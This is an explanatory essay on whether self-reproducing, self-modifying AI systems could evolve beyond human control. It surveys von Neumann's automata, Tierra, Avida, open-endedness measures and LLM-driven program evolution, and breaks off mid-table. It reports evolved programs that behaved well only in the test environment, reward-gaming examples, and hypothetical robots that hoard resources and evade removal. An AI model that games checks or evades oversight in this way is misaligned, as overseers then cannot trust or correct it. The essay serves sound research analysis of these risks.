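# Self-modifying and self-reproducing AI systems as a threshold for irreversible loss of human control

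## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A self-reproducing machine makes more machines like itself. A self-modifying machine changes its own program or body. Engineers have practical reasons to want both. Such machines could repair and multiply themselves where no repair crew can go, such as on other planets, and if a factory could build other factories, each one after the first would cost little. The fear that these machines might also evolve and eventually displace people is older than the computer. In *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their history of the subject, Taylor and Dorin trace this fear from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler through early science fiction. Most of the writers they cover thought machines would inevitably evolve greater intelligence. Only Karel Čapek, who wrote the play *R.U.R.*, gave much thought to whether people might control how robots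 reproduce.

The claim today concerns machines with four abilities: learning, physical self-modification, sensorimotor interaction (sensing the physical world, acting on it and adjusting to the result) and reproduction. It holds that if one kind of machine had all four, its descendants could start to evolve by natural selection, and that people could become unable to stop the process and might not notice when that happened.

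A reader can accept part of the claim and doubt the rest. The abilities might not set off evolution, the evolution might not escape control, and an escape might be obvious to everyone. According to *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), for example, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks the biologists who warn of it overstate how near it is.

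### A claim in pieces

No single work appears to state the whole claim. The closest is Bruiger (2018), *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, a self-archived philosophical essay. Bruiger argues that if one factor takes technology "irreversibly beyond human control", it is the capacity to program itself from what it learns, combined with the capacity to modify itself physically. He adds that physical artefacts able to copy and modify themselves might create their own environment and compete with the natural one for resources. He also thinks that a self-modifying program could change from a tool into an independent agent without anyone knowing. He discusses sensors and effectors (parts that act on the world, such as arms and wheels) separately, and argues that connecting an artificial mind to them would produce a robot but not an organism, because an organism's body results from a long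 history of natural selection. Bruiger relies on reasoning alone, without a model or measurements, so the essay is better evidence that most parts of the claim have been proposed together than that they form a sound argument.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, leaves out physical self-modification instead. His example is a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that if such a machine could also produce its own replacements, it might spread like an invasive species, even without high intelligence. *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, an online essay, considers machines that learn, adapt and reproduce their own hardware, and reaches the much stronger conclusion that controlling them is impossible in principle. It argues that whatever controlled such a system would have to be a system of the same kind, and so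 would need a controller too. This regress depends on the premise that the controller must be the same kind of system, which is not obviously true, since a firebreak can contain a fire without being anything like one.

Other parts of the claim come from separate fields, whose researchers do not always read each other's work. Evolutionary biology contributes the idea of evolvable AI, which is Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's term for AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution (abstract in The Living Library). In AI safety, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) warns that AIs that adapt after release may change thousands of times an hour without supervision and acquire behaviour that earlier tests did not cover. In robotics, *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes changes to a robot's software from changes to its body, and warns that either, if uncontrolled,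 may lead to unsafe actions or unintended changes in the robot's goals. Evidence for one of these parts is not yet evidence for the four-ability claim.

### The four abilities

A system learns when its experience changes what it does later. A spam filter learns because it sorts mail differently after its user marks some messages as junk, whereas a pocket calculator works the same way no matter how many sums it has done.

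There is no sharp boundary between learning and software self-modification, in which a system changes its own program. *Self-programming*, from the French computing laboratory LIRIS, distinguishes them by how a system uses what it learns. An ordinary learning program stores what it learns as data, which fixed instructions read as settings, while a self-programming one can run what it has learned as instructions. But the distinction also depends on how engineers divide up the system. *Self-Programming = Learning about* (2011) compares two designs that contain the same ten core processes. Improving those processes counts as self-programming in the design that makes them part of the built-in machinery, but only as learning in the design that places them among the contents the machinery works on. A rule that allowed learning and banned self-modification would first have to define which parts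 of a system count as its machinery.

Physical self-modification is a change that a machine makes to its own body. A computer-controlled milling machine does this in a weak sense when it swaps its cutter for another from a rack, because a person chose the cutters and wrote the program that swaps them. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't do even that, since its owner replaces its brushes. The claim requires a stronger form, in which a machine makes or picks new parts because of what it has learned.

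The vacuum cleaner does have sensorimotor interaction. It bumps a chair leg, backs off and tries another way. A desk fan acts on the room and senses nothing. Software can acquire the ability at second hand: as Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, points out, a program running in a computer may have sensors to read and real equipment to control. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to turn to any kind of problem.)

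Reproduction is the ability furthest from everyday life. It requires that copies can differ and that they pass their differences on, whereas self-replication only requires making a working copy, whether or not copies ever differ. A computer virus self-replicates, but Hossaini remarks that computer viruses do not mutate spontaneously, as far as anyone knows. No physical machine in the household reproduces; a photocopier, for example, copies documents but cannot copy itself. In 2021 Bruiger described the physical robot as not even producing itself, "let alone reproducing".

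Taylor and Dorin stress that self-reproduction always depends on both a structure and its surroundings. A computer virus, for example, relies on an entire computer to copy itself. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a machine can supply without outside help. A machine with more closure can reproduce in more places, but it has to be more complicated because it does more of the work itself.

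### Natural selection among machines

Reproduction alone is not enough for evolution by natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post, summarises three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary in their traits, the traits pass from parent to offspring, and some individuals survive and reproduce more than others because of those traits. None of them refers to flesh or genes. The second condition is heredity, the tendency of descendants to resemble their parent in traits that affect how many descendants they leave.

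Suppose a self-reproducing machine comes in two variants, quick and slow. Each quick machine leaves on average 1.1 copies in the next generation, and each slow one leaves 1.0. If the quick variant starts with a share *p* of the population, its share after *n* generations is *p* × 1.1ⁿ ÷ (*p* × 1.1ⁿ + 1 − *p*). The table gives this share for two starting values of *p*, one half and one in a thousand.

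| Generations | Quick variant's share, starting at one half | Quick variant's share, starting at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 93% |

An advantage of a tenth of a copy would be hard to spot in any one machine, but over a hundred generations it determines which variant is most common. If the quick variant starts out rare, someone who sampled a few dozen machines at generation 10 would almost certainly find no quick machines.

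The result in the table depends on each of Lewontin's conditions. Without variation, there is only one kind of machine. Without heredity, the offspring of quick machines are no quicker than those of other machines, so the extra copies don't increase the quick variant's share. If both variants leave the same number of copies, their shares change only by chance.

The arithmetic depends only on the ratio between the two numbers, so variants that left 0.99 and 0.9 copies would produce the same table even as the whole population shrank towards zero. Whether the population grows depends on the reproduction number, the average number of working copies each system makes before it fails or someone removes it. The population tends to grow if this number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. So selection can occur in a population that threatens nobody, and a threatening population can spread without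 it.

Nothing further happens in the example once the quick variant has outcompeted the others. Evolution is open-ended when it keeps producing new and more complex forms instead of settling into a fixed state. This requires a continuing supply of useful variation. John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines was an early account of how a machine might build another more complicated than itself.

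Machines could also inherit in ways that animals do not. A parent robot might copy the state of its control system, including what it learned during its lifetime, directly into its offspring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, emphasizes this in its release on evolvable AI and adds that such systems could improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. Taylor and Dorin are more cautious, noting that several authors doubt the reliability of one such scheme, in which a machine copies itself by inspecting its own body, and that researchers have explored this kind of inheritance little.

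Lewontin's three conditions can be met whether or not anyone does the selecting. In a breeder scenario, people decide which AI variants to copy, as a farmer decides which ram to breed from. In an ecosystem scenario, variants spread by their own success in an open environment and no person chooses. Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet the conditions. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* criticises that argument. Meeting the conditions would not by itself show that people had lost control, since a flock of sheep under a farmer's control also meets them.

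### Improving, copying, reproducing, evolving

Self-improvement changes a single machine, as when a chess program gets stronger by playing against itself. Self-replication produces more machines, which may all be identical. Reproduction produces more machines with differences that they pass on to their descendants. Evolution is a change in the make-up of a population over generations, so a single machine cannot evolve, just as a single bacterium cannot. As a population evolves, some lineages become more common and others less, where a lineage is a system together with all its descendants.

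Writers on robots often use these words differently. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, defines "self-evolution" as the sustained growth of a system's physical understanding and skill through experience that it increasingly helps to select. This definition describes self-improvement. It covers a robot with a fixed body and human support, and explicitly does not require biological evolution. *Machine Evolution*, an online essay, makes the opposite mistake by defining its subject as the process by which machines change over successive generations. That definition includes cars, even though cars do not make other cars.

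A harder case is a machine that designs its own successor. The World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* (2015) treats such a machine as in effect "a robot that can reproduce and evolve", and describes it as something to monitor carefully but not fear. When each version builds a better one, Taylor and Dorin call the process a kind of supercharged evolution, and say they know of no serious scientific investigation of it. The comparison with evolution is loose, because a single chain of successors has no rival variants for natural selection to act on, and each step results from design rather than success in leaving copies. If the machine built many different successors and left them to compete, natural selection would apply.

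Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that the outcome depends on whether machines evolve. He expects an advanced machine that can rewrite its own utility function (the measure of success it works to maximise) to simplify that function sooner or later and fall idle. In an evolving population, however, the implicit goal always reduces to persistence, and Menezes concludes that people could not control superhuman machines under those conditions. If he is right, only an evolving population stays dangerous. But the argument is theoretical and assumes that a capable machine would choose to simplify its utility function.

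### Thresholds and irreversibility

"Threshold" can refer to a capability, such as the first machine able to reproduce with heritable differences. This is a property of the design that a bench test could establish. It can also refer to a growth rate, the point at which the reproduction number passes 1. That depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine, since a program that spreads through badly defended computers may die out among well-defended ones. Or it can refer to a point of no return, after which people have no means left of stopping the spread. A system may pass one of these thresholds and still be far from another. Computer worms have often passed the growth threshold and spread rapidly, but they were nowhere near a point of no return, because administrators were able to clean them up.

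Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, use "threshold" to mean a measurable degree of evolvability, set by regulators, at which an AI deployment warrants controls on replication and heredity. Like a speed limit, such a threshold can be set well below the level that is dangerous. Bruiger wants people to find the threshold between tools and fully autonomous entities and never cross it. But he also describes an ambiguous zone between the two and says neural networks are already in it, which makes his rule hard to follow.

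Loss of control is irreversible when no action still available to people would restore their ability to stop or direct the AI systems. This definition depends on which actions count as available. For example, switching off every computer on Earth would stop any program running on them, but it would also shut down hospitals and water supplies. Someone who counts that as an available action will put the point of no return later than someone who does not.

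Irreversible loss of control also differs from irreversible damage. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the Rio Declaration, which concerns threats of "serious or irreversible damage". An oil spill can do permanent damage by wiping out a rare species, even if engineers regain control by plugging the leak within a week. Control can also be lost permanently with less damage. Hossaini names both smallpox and zebra mussels as invaders that cause widespread harm without intelligence. Smallpox killed on a vast scale before vaccination campaigns eradicated it, while the far less deadly zebra mussels are still in the Great Lakes because nobody has found a way to remove them.

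## What lets a self-copying machine keep evolving?

Samuel Butler began writing about evolving machines within a few years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). A treatise inside his novel *Erewhon* (1872) argues that machines already have a reproductive system even though people do much of the work, just as red clover has one even though it needs bees. According to *The Next Evolution*, Butler also thought that a group of different machines might reproduce collectively, and that machines could live like parasites on people who unintentionally drove the machines' evolution. But he could not say what a machine would need inside it to build another, or why an improvement in one machine should appear in the next.

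*Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, calls machines that can only copy themselves "standard-replicators" and those that can evolve "evo-replicators". "Maker-replicators" manufacture other goods as well as copies of themselves. Hardware engineers mostly want maker-replicators, and they usually treat evolution as a danger to prevent through design. Most work on software replicators aims at evolution. So nearly everything known about how artificial replicators evolve comes from programs, in worlds where the experimenter decides how hard it is to obtain parts and energy.

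The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the first rigorous theory in the late 1940s, wanted a machine that could manufacture and evolve.

### Reading and copying the description

In a December 1949 lecture included in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann described two beliefs that each seem obvious but conflict. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than what it makes, because it has to hold a complete description of the product and the rules for making it. Machines that build machines should therefore get simpler with each generation. The second is that living things can become more complicated over generations, since today's organisms descend from far simpler ones.

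To examine the conflict, von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among a practically unlimited supply of loose parts. These came in about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and tools that weld or cut a joint. He admitted that he chose the parts by common sense. Parts as capable as whole organisms would assume away the problem, while parts as small as atoms would obscure it with chemical detail. He also left out fuel and energy, planning to address them later.

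One way to reproduce would be for a machine to inspect an object, list its parts and connections, and build a duplicate, because such a machine could then inspect itself. Von Neumann preferred to work from a description. The parts of a machine join up in every direction, so an inspecting machine has trouble keeping track of which ones it has already listed. A description can be a simple chain of marks, and a chain is easy to copy. His design has four elements:

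- The constructor, A, takes the description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, makes B and A work in the right order, fastens a description to the new machine and cuts it loose.
- The description, φ, specifies A, B and C.

One round of reproduction then goes as follows:

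1. The parent starts as (A + B + C) + φ.
2. B turns the one description into three, giving (A + B + C) + φ + φ + φ.
3. A reads one description, uses it up and builds what it specifies, giving (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ + φ.
4. C fastens one of the remaining descriptions to the new machine and releases it. There are now two complete machines, each of them (A + B + C) + φ.

In the lecture, B made only two copies of the description, which left the parent without one. The book's editor, Arthur Burks, noted that making a third copy fixes this.

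The description covers A, B and C but not itself, because a description of itself would also have to be described, and so on without end. The copier avoids this problem because it can duplicate a chain of marks whatever they mean. The machine must both read the description to build a child and copy it so that the child can reproduce too. Living cells also use DNA in these two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Biologists worked out the details after von Neumann's lectures. In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp call his models strikingly prescient, but add that the specific benefits of reproducing this way are still in question.

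One benefit is a clean form of heredity. Suppose the machine also carries a drill, D, which does useful work but plays no part in reproduction, and that the description now covers D as well. What a random fault does depends on where it falls:

| Where the fault falls | What follows |
|---|---|
| The drill itself | The fault stays with this machine, since the child's drill comes from the description |
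| The working parts of A, B or C | The machine usually fails to reproduce properly |
| The passage describing A, B or C | The machine builds a child, but the child is sterile |
| The passage describing the drill | The child has a different drill, and so do its descendants |

The last row shows an inherited mutation. The constructor reads the altered passage and builds the altered drill, and the copier passes the altered passage on with everything else. Von Neumann made the capacity for inherited mutation part of what he meant by self-reproduction, partly to exclude growing crystals, which make more of themselves in a naive sense.

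The copier has to be accurate, though not perfect. If a description has *L* marks and the copier gets each one wrong with probability *u*, the share of flawless copies is (1 − *u*)ᴸ. For a description of 100,000 marks, about 90% of copies are flawless at one error per million marks, 37% at one per 100,000, and about one in 22,000 at one per 10,000. If every error were fatal, a machine with the highest of these error rates would have to make about 22,000 copies to leave one good one, and its lineage would die out. Real errors are often harmless, so a lineage can tolerate a higher error rate than this calculation implies. A copier that never erred would preserve the lineage but produce no variation for selection to act on.

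### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann resolved his dilemma by proposing that both beliefs are true, on either side of a threshold. A machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above that minimum can build others as complex as itself or more so. Above the threshold, the process can become what he called "explosive".

The argument depends on the constructor being general. A machine consisting of A, B and C can receive a description that covers A, B, C and a drill, and it will then build a machine with a drill, which it lacks itself. The extra complexity comes from the description, and von Neumann conceded that a description is as complex as the thing it describes. But lengthening a description is much easier than redesigning the constructor, and random changes can do some of the lengthening. *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor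 and Dorin's chapter on this period, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought biology had proved von Neumann right because, as organisms became more complex, evolution extended the genetic instructions and left the basic biochemical machinery alone.

Von Neumann's argument is strong as a proof of possibility but much weaker as an estimate. He put the threshold "in the millions" of parts but said he had no good figure, and he had no definition of complexity beyond counting parts. In a later manuscript he listed five questions about automata and promised affirmative answers to those on construction and self-reproduction. The fifth asked whether machines building machines could progress from simpler to more complicated types and from less to more efficient ones. He made no such promise for that question, because nobody had defined "efficient" clearly enough. He had shown that a machine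 can build one more complex than itself, but not that natural selection would favour the more complex machine.

Von Neumann never saw his design run. His detailed version replaced the floating parts with a grid of square cells, and *From Idea to Reality* puts one machine with its description at roughly 200,000 cells, far more than computers of the time could handle. No implementation appeared until 1995, when Umberto Pesavento, an Italian high-school student, programmed one with some simplifications. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he could show the constructor working but lacked the computing power to simulate the full self-replication process. The design also cannot repair itself, so outside damage would easily stop it.

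The threshold also depends on how much of the work the surroundings do, so "in the millions" is not a fixed law. The first person to evolve programs on a computer began with a world that did nearly all of the work.

### From bare numbers to parasites

Nils Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, began his experiments in 1953 on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He simulated a row of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number. Under his first rule, a number *n* stayed where it was and also copied itself *n* squares away, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. For example, a 3 in square 10 would put another 3 in square 13. If two numbers collided in a square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation.

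Barricelli's numbers reproduced, varied and inherited, but the system adapted only until it reached a stable state and then produced nothing further of interest. Barricelli complained that however many mutations occurred, the numbers would never become anything more complex than "plain numbers". In this earliest experimental test of what keeps evolution going, reproduction with heritable differences was not enough.

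He then changed the rule so that a number could copy itself only with help from another number in a particular position. Groups of numbers that supported one another's copying began to form and spread. Barricelli saw parasites, groups that could repair damage, and a succession of dominant kinds over thousands of generations. He set successful groups against each other and concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive. In 1959 and 1960 he used a simple board game, Tac Tix, to decide which of two rival groups got a contested square, with part of each group's sequence serving as its strategy. In several runs a growing share of the groups played with some skill, but the gains were inconsistent, and in at least one run a parasite arose that stopped its host from improving.

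In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), real computer programs evolved in a shared memory, competing for processor time and space. Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, that measured itself, claimed a free block of memory and copied itself there instruction by instruction. Instructions occasionally changed at random. Ray did not give the programs a task or score them. When the memory filled up, the system removed programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made errors.

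In Tierra, shorter programs had an advantage because they took less time to copy. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that lacked the copying routine. A Tierra program finds its routines by searching for a marker pattern, and if its own code has no match, the search continues into neighbouring memory. The short programs therefore used a neighbour's copying routine to copy themselves. These parasites could reproduce only near a host, much as a virus needs a cell. Hosts then evolved resistance, and later programs diverted the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Later runs also produced a complete self-copier of only 22 instructions. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) notes that tens of thousands of distinct programs could arise from the single ancestor.

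Ray designed none of the parasites in Tierra, which arose from nothing more than copying, error and limited space. Many of the successful programs had lost some of their ancestors' code. Machines above von Neumann's threshold can produce more complex descendants, but whether complexity rises depends on selection, and it is a disadvantage where shorter programs copy faster.

### Building up a complex function

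The clearest experiment on rising complexity used Avida, a successor to Tierra in which programs can earn extra processor time by doing useful calculations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and colleagues started populations from an ancestor that could only copy itself. They rewarded nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, called EQU for "equals", compares two strings of binary digits and reports where they match. NAND was the only logic instruction available, and a program needs at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement to perform EQU.

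EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It evolved in none of a second set of 50, in which the researchers rewarded EQU but not the simpler functions. A chance mutation was very unlikely to assemble the whole function at once, but programs that had evolved simpler functions already had parts of it, and the last step took only one or two mutations. No particular simpler function was necessary. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared but useful later.

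However, people had chosen the nine functions that Avida rewarded and set the size of each reward. Avida showed that selection can build something complicated when a series of smaller rewards leads up to it. Results from those nine functions can't settle whether an environment would provide such a series without anyone designing it.

### Passing the test and missing the point

Researchers who set rewards have often got results they did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects such stories from dozens of researchers. In one, Karl Sims was evolving virtual creatures to move quickly over the ground. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over and scored well for the speed of the fall. In another, researchers were evolving repairs to a faulty sorting program and checked whether the numbers in its output were in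 order. One version passed by returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

In a third, more troubling case, Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to prevent evolution from speeding up replication. After each mutation, he tested the new program in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off for a while, then climbed again. The programs had evolved to stop replicating in response to the test environment's inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. Ofria made the test inputs resemble those of the main environment. Programs then evolved that used their speed-enhancing abilities only some of the time, at random, so a fraction of them passed. The programs did not need to understand that they were being tested, because any variant that happened to behave differently in the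 two environments left more descendants.

A collection of surprising stories doesn't show how common such surprises are, since nobody contributes the runs that went as planned. Schmidgall and Hays provide a small check on this, because they chose their environments in advance and reported the first solutions they obtained. They gave their programs no score to maximise. Each program was a small neural network that lived until it failed at a game, and the longer it lived, the more chances it had to place a mutated copy in a neighbouring cell.

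In Pong, where losing a point meant death, the programs came to hold the paddle at a spot from which the computer opponent always returned the ball to the same place, so the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, where clearing the screen also ended the game, they shot all but one of the aliens and then dodged. In a boxing game where being punched once meant death, the winning programs stood in a corner and jabbed, which made the opponent walk in and back away without punching. A robot arm that had to touch targets to gain energy spun rapidly, sweeping the whole area, but this behaviour disappeared when the experimenters made movement use energy.

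The repair was easy because someone had noticed the problem and could change the rules. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why it may get harder. An experimenter has an ideal objective, such as a helpful and capable machine, but the system has an explicit incentive, which in natural selection is only to survive and reproduce. If evolution then produces agents that learn, those agents acquire incentives of their own, which can differ from the explicit one. The standard example is people, whose hunger and sexual desire helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but who now overeat and use contraception. Correcting the explicit incentive can therefore close the gap between it and the experimenter's objective, but not the gap between it and the agents' own incentives.

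### Why artificial evolution stalls

Biological evolution has kept producing new forms for billions of years, but artificial evolution typically has a lively beginning and then settles down. Barricelli's bare numbers reached a stable state, and the burst of parasites and counter-parasites in Tierra tended to give way to small variations on established types. According to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, researchers are still trying to give their software the ongoing creativity of biological evolution, and have called this a grand challenge for the field. The most important evidence against the fear of runaway machine evolution is that decades of deliberate effort have not reliably produced the sustained evolution that some people worry could arise by accident.

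In some systems, evolution stops because the problem has been solved. One of Schmidgall and Hays's experiments had 32 cells, each with room for one network that had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The first 200 networks kept the pole up for about 100 time steps on average. Near the 225th, the average jumped to 1,500. Soon after the 300th, a network appeared that never dropped the pole, and its copies filled the grid. After that no network died, and since a copy could enter only an empty cell, none could reproduce either. Barricelli's game players faced a similar limit, because Tac Tix was the only thing they could get better at.

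Taylor and Dorin find another reason in how the systems read their hereditary information. Barricelli fixed the rules that turned a sequence of numbers into a game strategy, so mutations could not change them. In von Neumann's machine, the description includes the constructor that reads it. A mutation could therefore, in principle, change how the machine reads its description, and later generations might inherit a better language for specifying complicated machines. But most changes to the constructor are fatal, and *The Next Evolution* points out that von Neumann's constructor did not evolve from simple beginnings by natural selection, so nothing ensured that it would be robust or easy to improve.

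Selection may also not consistently favor complexity. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, measured the complexity of brain activity in creatures in a simulated ecosystem. He concluded that evolution always guides changes in complexity, but "not in a single direction". Tierra's shrinking programs fit that finding, as do the many parasites in nature that have lost organs their ancestors needed.

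One proposed remedy is to let the evolving things become one another's environment. The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask suggested in the early 1960s that interactions between machines would drive their continued evolution, since each improvement in one kind creates a new problem for the others. This happened with Barricelli's groups and Tierra's parasites, but it was not enough, because both worlds still stabilized or failed to improve consistently.

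Another possibility is that the experiments have simply been too small and too short. The ecosystem in Ray's computer memory was tiny compared with a pond. Taylor and Dorin warn that an experiment started from something like the first chemical replicators might take a very long time to yield any complex behaviour. A plateau after thousands of generations does not rule out a later rise. The weakness of this explanation is that it is hard to refute, since its supporters can attribute any failure to a run that was too short.

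Machines loose in the outside world may not plateau as these systems did. The systems that stalled were closed worlds with few things to exploit, whereas a machine on the internet or in a quarry would face surroundings that keep changing. Even machines that have stopped evolving can do harm by spreading.

### Measuring open-endedness

Judging whether a system has stalled requires a definition of novelty. The oldest widely used method, from Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, gives each variant, such as a gene, one point for every time step in which it exists. Useless variants can also persist by luck, so researchers compare these scores with those from a "neutral shadow", a parallel population with the same births and deaths, but in which individuals are chosen at random to reproduce or die. Scores higher than any in the shadow suggest that a variant persisted because it was useful. Evolution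 counts as unbounded if such variants keep arriving and either their number or their average score keeps growing.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard applied the method in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998). They found unbounded evolution in the fossil record but not in Echo, a well-known artificial ecosystem. In 2001, Alastair Channon reported that Geb, his simulated world of competing creatures, also met the test for unbounded evolution. Few people took this to mean that Geb rivalled the biosphere. The statistic measures a continuing supply of useful variants, which a system can have without its inhabitants becoming much more complicated.

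Later researchers therefore split the question up. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar, Wiser and colleagues, 2019) first discards lineages that soon die out, then measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately, so a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a system as open-ended if its output keeps surprising an observer but becomes more predictable as the observer studies more of its history. Television static fails this test because studying it doesn't make it more predictable. The definition suits many kinds of system, but whether a system qualifies depends on the observer, and one with a poor memory will find novelty for longer.

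### Language models as a source of variants

Random changes usually break a program. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that a programmer might have made, and many more of these work. If artificial evolution had stalled because it lacked useful variation, language models should help.

Using language models to generate variants has helped with problem solving. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to rewrite promising ones, and scores the results automatically. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the usual method, applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needs 49. But people supply the problem and the scoring program, and the evolving programs do not copy themselves. The process resembles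 selective breeding with an unusually inventive source of variants, and there is no reason to continue the search once the score stops rising.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions Pask had in mind. A language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. Each new program has to beat its predecessors, so the task changes every round. Over many rounds, the programs became better at fighting human-written opponents they had not met before. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which is evidence against an endless supply of new forms. However, Core War may have only one good general strategy, in which case a richer game would give a different result.

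The convergence of separate runs is also relevant to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that human-level intelligence would probably not reappear if life's history ran again. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the biological evidence on such reruns as mixed, and suggest that open-ended search may have regularities that would let people predict its results. The convergence is slight evidence of such a regularity, but it comes from one game with one way of generating variants.

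In both systems the programs change while the language model stays the same. The model acts like Barricelli's fixed rules, since mutations in the evolving programs cannot alter it, but it is far more capable. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) lets more of the system change by having a coding agent rewrite its own code, but the underlying language model still stays fixed. Longer runs could test how much novelty a population can draw from an unchanging model before the supply runs out.

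## Why would the four abilities be more dangerous together than apart?

The experiments in artificial evolution ran on hardware that people powered and could switch off. A machine with all four abilities might find its own power and build its own hardware, so its evolution might continue without an owner. The argument that this would end in a permanent loss of control has seven premises, followed by its conclusion:

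1. The machines reproduce with heritable differences.
2. Some of those differences affect how many working copies a machine leaves.
3. No person decides which machines reproduce, so variants that leave more copies become more common.
4. Learning and self-modification keep supplying useful new variants, so evolution does not settle down.
5. The traits that spread include some that harm people, such as taking resources and avoiding removal.
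6. The machines obtain their own energy and materials, so people cannot stop them by withholding supplies.
7. Attempts to remove the machines miss some, whose descendants are harder to remove.
8. Therefore, people eventually can no longer reverse the result.

The premise that some heritable differences would affect reproduction is plausible, since this happens in almost any varied population. The premise that nobody decides which machines reproduce depends on people as well as machines, because it would be false if an owner approved every new machine. The claim that evolution would not settle down is the weakest on present evidence, since artificial evolution has often stalled. The seven premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion, because a population could evolve, harm people and supply itself, yet spread slowly enough for people to remove it.

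### A line of warehouse robots

Imagine a company with 200 robots that carry crates between shelves and loading docks. At first they have only sensorimotor interaction. They read labels, steer around pallets and stop when someone steps in front of them, always following the same program. The manufacturer's engineers decide which design to build, and the company decides how many to buy.

The company then installs software that learns. Each robot adapts to the building during its working life, for example by learning which aisles are busy at noon. What it has learned is lost when it wears out, unless someone copies its settings. Suppose that every night the company gives the whole fleet the settings of the robot that moved the most crates that day. The settings now vary, get passed on and spread according to results, with the company as breeder. One robot has learned to occupy a charging point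 long before its battery runs low, so it keeps working while others wait. It moves the most crates, which is the company's chosen measure of success. The company therefore copies its settings, including the charging habit, which nobody chose. The next day the whole fleet crowds the chargers and moves fewer crates than before.

Next the company adds a workshop with a 3D printer and a rack of parts, and lets the robots alter their own bodies. A robot that keeps dropping wide crates prints itself a wider gripper. As in von Neumann's scheme, other robots inherit the change only if it is also made in the description from which they are built. If the robot adds the wider gripper to its design file, every robot later made from that file will start with one, so self-modification can let a machine pass on what it learned.

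This could be much faster than waiting for a lucky copying error. If such an error produced the wider gripper once in a million copies, a workshop building 1,000 robots a year would take about a thousand years to get one. The learning robot arrived at it after only a few weeks of dropping crates. Robots would pass on mistaken lessons just as easily, and a gripper that suits one warehouse might be useless in another. The robots now decide how to change their own bodies, but the company still decides which design files to send to the manufacturer.

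Finally, the workshop becomes able to assemble complete robots, each from the design file of an existing one. Reproduction lets changes accumulate, because a new robot starts with the improvements of its parent and grandparent and can add its own. As long as a manager approves each build, the company still chooses which designs are copied. But after several hundred approvals, the company decides that the manager's time is better spent on other work, and it lets any robot start a build whenever a bay and the parts are available.

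Nobody now decides which design the workshop copies. A robot leaves more offspring if it reaches the bay first, hoards motors or avoids the crew that collects old robots for scrap. Designs that produce any of these behaviours become common because the workshop builds more of them, whether or not the robots want offspring.

The fleet has moved from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem scenario, although the robots have the same abilities they had under the manager. The boundary can also be blurred, for example by a manager who approves every request without reading it and so exercises no real control. Rana and Singh argue that the distinction will be difficult to govern without measurable thresholds.

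Even at this stage the company can regain control. It buys the motors, chips and electricity, so it can stop the workshop within a day. The company would lose control for good only if the robots could get these supplies elsewhere, or if it could no longer stop them for some other reason.

### Taking away one ability at a time

| Ability removed | What the machines can still do | Danger that remains |
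|---|---|---|
| Learning | Evolve through copying errors, as bacteria do | A pest that adapts over generations but not within one lifetime |
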